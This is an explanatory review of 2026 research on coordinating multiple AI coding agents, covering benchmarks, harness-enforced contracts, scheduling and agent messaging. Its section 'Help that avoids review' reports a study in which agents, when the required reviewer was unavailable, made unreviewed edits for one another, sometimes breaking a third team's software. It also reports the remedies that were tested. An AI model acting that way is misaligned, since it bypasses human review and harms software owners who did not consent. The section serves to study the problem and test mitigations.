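In May 2026, the benchmark's developers repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and found a much smaller gap. CooperBench (2026) compared one agent with two forms of teamwork. In one, peers each built a feature and exchanged code through Git, the standard tool for tracking and merging changes. In the other, a lead and a member shared a task list and a page of notes, and the lead combined their work.

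| Arrangement | Success | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two peers | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Lead and member | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| Lead and member, without a set protocol | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

The agent software and the way of sharing code changed along with the model, so the rise from 25% to 51% is not due to the model alone. In 32% of peer pairs, both agents submitted identical changes, a new problem that arose because they had copied from each other until only one feature was left.

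The second agent improved the result but slowed the work, because the lead usually worked for about two minutes after the member had finished, mostly on integration. The shared notes seem to have mattered most. In a smaller test, the team solved 31 of 50 tasks with all its tools and 15 of 46 without the notes. Removing the protocol for how the two agents should interact did not hurt performance.

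Strong models can coordinate well in simpler settings such as cooperative games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), they remained effective in versions of Yokai where earlier methods failed, but in Hanabi they did worse than specialised methods on two of three measures. Weaker models scored lower. These games have fixed rules and a small set of moves, whereas two coding agents may first have to discover that they need to agree on something.

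### Agents that work for different people

CooperBench presents the agents as teammates. In ParallACT, a benchmark by Mediratta and colleagues, two developers have each delegated a task without consulting the other. It contains 155 pairs of requests. In 85 pairs, the requests conflict, as in the sorting example, but a joint solution exists. The other 70 pairs are complementary, so the two pieces of code have to fit together. They would not fit if, for example, one agent wrote a function that returns a list and the other wrote code that expects a dictionary.

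Claude Opus 4.8 ran on 50 conflicting and 35 complementary pairs of requests. Token use, a measure of how much text the model processed and wrote, is reported relative to that of one agent given both requests.

| Arrangement | Conflicting: success | Conflicting: cost | Complementary: success | Complementary: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
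| Aware, no messages | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Free messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| One after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two turns each | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |

Agents that were told about each other solved five more of the 50 conflicting pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Letting them exchange messages increased token use more than it increased success. Taking turns recovered most of the loss on conflicting pairs with almost no extra tokens, but a second round of turns was not worth the additional tokens. On conflicting pairs, agents that were unaware of each other used about 4.5 times as many tokens per success as a single agent, while agents that took turns used about 1.4 times as many.

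Three open-weight models, each tested in two harnesses, showed the same pattern. On conflicting pairs, their average success rate fell from 60% to 19% when the agents worked in parallel and returned to 60% when they took turns. The researchers chose pairs that require coordination, so these figures don't measure how often agents conflict in ordinary projects.

When agents took turns, the second agent sometimes overwrote the first one's work. The first request then succeeded in 37% of runs, compared with 73% otherwise. Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised the share of handovers with overwriting from 15% to 30%. Agents often treated the other agent's edits as failed attempts at their own task and replaced them. Without the history, they sometimes assumed the same code was part of the existing program and built on it.

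### Messages that nobody reads in time

The agents' messages to each other were better than in January. Mediratta and colleagues found that, on conflicting tasks, 88% of the conversations they analysed dealt with the code in dispute and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But about a third of the messages went unread, and recipients read less than a quarter before making their first edit. Agents mostly checked for messages at the start and end of a turn.

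A harness could fix part of this by delivering each message automatically. The original CooperBench harness did so with older models, and messages still did not raise success. Agents that received a message in time could also fail to do what they had agreed, for instance when each left the merging to the other.

Giving the agents better information helped more than letting them message each other. When each agent also saw the exact text of its partner's request, success on conflicting tasks rose to 56%. In 85% of those conversations, the agents decided who would own the disputed code. Sometimes one agent did all the work and the other withdrew, which resolved the conflict without teamwork.

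### Findings and contracts that the harness enforces

*AECP* (Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol; Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes all free-form messages between agents. The system, which builds new programs, gives the harness much of the work that agents tend to neglect.

1. A lead agent divides the program into modules, notes which ones depend on each other and assigns them to workers.
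2. A worker that learns something useful records it with the code it concerns, for example that a function returns nothing when a user doesn't exist. The worker can attach a small test, and the harness rejects the finding if the test contradicts it.
3. When another worker opens that code, the harness shows it the finding.
4. Before writing a module, a worker records a contract that lists the module's functions, their inputs and what they return. The harness creates placeholders from the contract, so that other workers can write code that uses the module before it exists.
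5. The harness compares the finished module with its contract and rejects any mismatch it can prove without running the code.
6. If a contract changes, the harness identifies the workers who depend on it. They cannot finish until they have read the new version.

Steps 3 and 6 address the unread messages in ParallACT, and step 5 addresses broken commitments. In one set of runs, at least one module violated its contract in 54% of tasks, so the checks were often needed.

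Xue and colleagues tested five models on three sets of programming projects. Compared with a team that exchanged free-form messages, AECP raised the average share of tests passed from about 41% to 52%, a relative gain of 28.2%, and cut the time by 16.5%. A single agent passed 47%, so more than half of the gain only made up for the free-form team's shortfall against a single agent. AECP also used 46% more tokens than the single agent. With Claude Opus 4.8 on one of the three sets, the single agent scored 0.71 and AECP 0.70.

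Using several workers is therefore not always worthwhile. When the lead could choose the number of workers, it used only one on 39 of 104 projects. The average score was the same as with three workers on every project, and the work took 19% less time.

The contracts specify the form of the code more than its meaning. For example, a contract for the date function from the introduction might state that it takes a date and returns text. Both the day-first and month-first versions satisfy that contract, so the harness would accept the change that broke the accounting transfer. Workers who must reread a contract are also still responsible for adapting their own code.

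*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that enforcement matters. In this system, agents propose rules after repeated problems, such as requiring a review before anyone merges a changed interface. New teams passed 25% of test cases without inherited rules, 35% when they could read the rules and 41% when the software also enforced them. On 47 CooperBench pairs with Claude Opus 4.6, one agent solved 26, two ordinary peers solved 13 and two peers under Relic solved 28. Relic made up for the loss from using two agents, but its lead of two pairs over the single agent is too small to count as an advantage. Du and colleagues also excluded 183 CooperBench pairs, more than a quarter of the benchmark, from their main test as broken, so readers should treat absolute scores on it with some caution.

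### Deciding who works when

A planner can try to prevent collisions before the agents start. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) describes a system in which each task comes with a list of the files it will change and the interfaces it relies on. Tasks that change the same file go into separate batches, and an agent that changes an interface merges its work before the agents that use that interface merge theirs. Both sorting requests would change the same file, so the second would wait for the first.

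Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, includes a test in which one agent changes an invoice field from dollars to cents while another writes code that adds up the invoices. The two files merge cleanly, but the total is wrong unless the second agent adapts. Claude Opus 4.8 failed all 15 runs without coordination and all 15 runs with a warning that a teammate might be editing the file. It succeeded in all 15 runs with the plan.

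The plan also told the second agent exactly how the field would change, so it is unclear whether the early timing or the detail made the difference. Muku wrote the lists of files by hand, which is the hard part in a real project. Contrary to one hypothesis, sending an agent only the relevant fact instead of a whole codebase did not make its answers more accurate, though it did shrink the input from as many as 280,000 tokens to about 155.

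Claim Plane (Nikolaev, 2026) grants edit permission in a similar way, but a planning model writes the declarations. Nikolaev tested it on 30 CooperBench pairs, with three runs each. It has a cautious version, which reserves everything an agent says it might change, and a selective version, which reserves only what the agent is sure to change and decides on the rest as it comes up.

| Policy | Successful runs | Runs in which the agents took turns | Estimated time |
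|---|---|---|---|
| Always parallel | 23% | 0% | 134 s |
| Cautious | 50% | 97% | 188 s |
| Selective | 22% | 40% | 172 s |
| Always in turn | 50% | 100% | 181 s |

The cautious version doubled the success rate, but almost entirely by making the agents take turns. Agents can take turns without declarations, and doing so is slightly faster. The selective version kept more work parallel but stopped 46 of its 90 runs because an agent tried to edit code outside its declaration. In 45 of those runs, the declaration named the right file but the wrong part of it.

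CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) reports the same difficulty and concludes that nobody can divide such work in advance without conflict, because the agents only learn which code they must change as they write it. On 14 closely linked pairs, parallel designs solved two or three and a single agent solved five. Agents that took turns also solved five, or eight if the first agent left a test that the second had to keep passing. On each of two other sets, adding the test led to one fewer success. These numbers are very small, but the test takes little extra work and targets a specific failure, in which the second agent breaks the first one's feature.

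### What a common protocol can settle

Companies are standardising how agents connect. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives models a common way to use tools. Google's Agent2Agent, announced in 2025, gives agents from different makers a common way to exchange tasks and results. Without such standards, developers would need a custom connection for every pair of systems.

Muku points out that these protocols do not specify what information to send, to whom or in what order. The experiments above suggest that this is the larger problem. Mediratta and colleagues tried two message systems, a shared file and separate inboxes, and neither was significantly better. A standard format would have helped the two sorting agents only if one had known the other existed and asked about the sorting command before editing it.

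### Help that avoids review

Cooperation between agents can be a problem when it bypasses review. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents separate tasks in a shared codebase where each owned certain files. An agent that needed a change to the other's file had to ask a reviewer, which the researchers then made unavailable. The software enforced ownership, so the blocked agent could not make the change itself. The owner often made it instead, without review, although nobody had asked the agents to help each other or rewarded them for it.

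Across four models, this happened at least once in 59% of the runs, each of which contained ten tasks without a reviewer. In an adapted version of CooperBench, the figure was 95%. In some tasks, an obvious solution would break the software of a third team that was not part of the conversation. In these tasks, 44% of the favours broke that team's software, even though a safe solution always existed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always found the safe solution, while the rates for the other three models ranged from 25% to 75%. The tasks lacked a reviewer by design, so these figures describe what agents do when the approved route is closed, a situation that may be rare in practice.

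The researchers tried several remedies with one model, GPT-6 Luna. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours from 86% of tasks to 61%. Favours continued because owners still saw the requests and acted on them. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required stopped favours completely, but the blocked agents could not finish. Reports on which edits had broken other software cut the share of favours that caused harm from 44% to 21%, though favours became slightly more common. A company that mainly wants to avoid damage might prefer the reports. If review is essential, as it may be for security, file permissions are not enough, and the rules also have to limit what an agent may change for someone else's task.

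### Showing people what a team of agents is doing

To find out why a merged program fails, a developer has to follow several agents' traces and the messages the agents sent each other. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people at one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems. As developers, they wanted to see what information each agent had when it made a decision. They thought a plain account of what the system can and cannot do was more useful for users. Others needed audit records that show where an answer came from.

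One participant suggested displaying the agents' conversation as a group chat. ParallACT shows that such a chat could contain a sensible agreement about the sorting command but hide the fact that one agent read it only after finishing its edit. A useful record would also show when each agent read a message and what it changed afterwards.

The "catch-22" in the title concerns timing. One participant thought customers first want proof that a system works and ask for transparency only once they depend on it. By then, transparency may be harder to add. The interviews show what builders want, but not whether any display helps people find faults.

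### Why centrally organised teams do better

Teams of agents have nevertheless produced impressive work. In December 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. According to Radar Digital, a team of agents developed the proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems.

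Mediratta and colleagues contrast such a team, which has one goal, with ParallACT, where separate people set the tasks and no one sees them all. A planner that knew about both sorting requests could give them to one agent, or tell each agent about the other's request.

Mathematics probably also suits a team better than shared code does. A lemma, or intermediate result, has an exact statement, so once a computer has checked its proof, another agent can use the lemma without knowing how the proof works. A function's interface usually specifies less of what the function does, as the date example shows. Agents can also discard failed proof attempts and keep one that succeeds, whereas every requested feature has to work in the merged program.

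In the coding experiments, central organisation brought smaller benefits. The lead-and-member team in the GPT-5.5 test solved about six percentage points more of the tasks than a single agent. In ParallACT, Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly worse when it delegated the two requests to helpers than when it handled both itself. It scored 58% instead of 62% on conflicting tasks and 77% instead of 86% on complementary ones. Central planning also requires someone to collect all the requests before work begins. This is easy for two developers, but Mediratta and colleagues argue that it is impractical for a company where thousands of people change the same code, because everyone would have to wait for the planner and a single fault in it could stop all the work.
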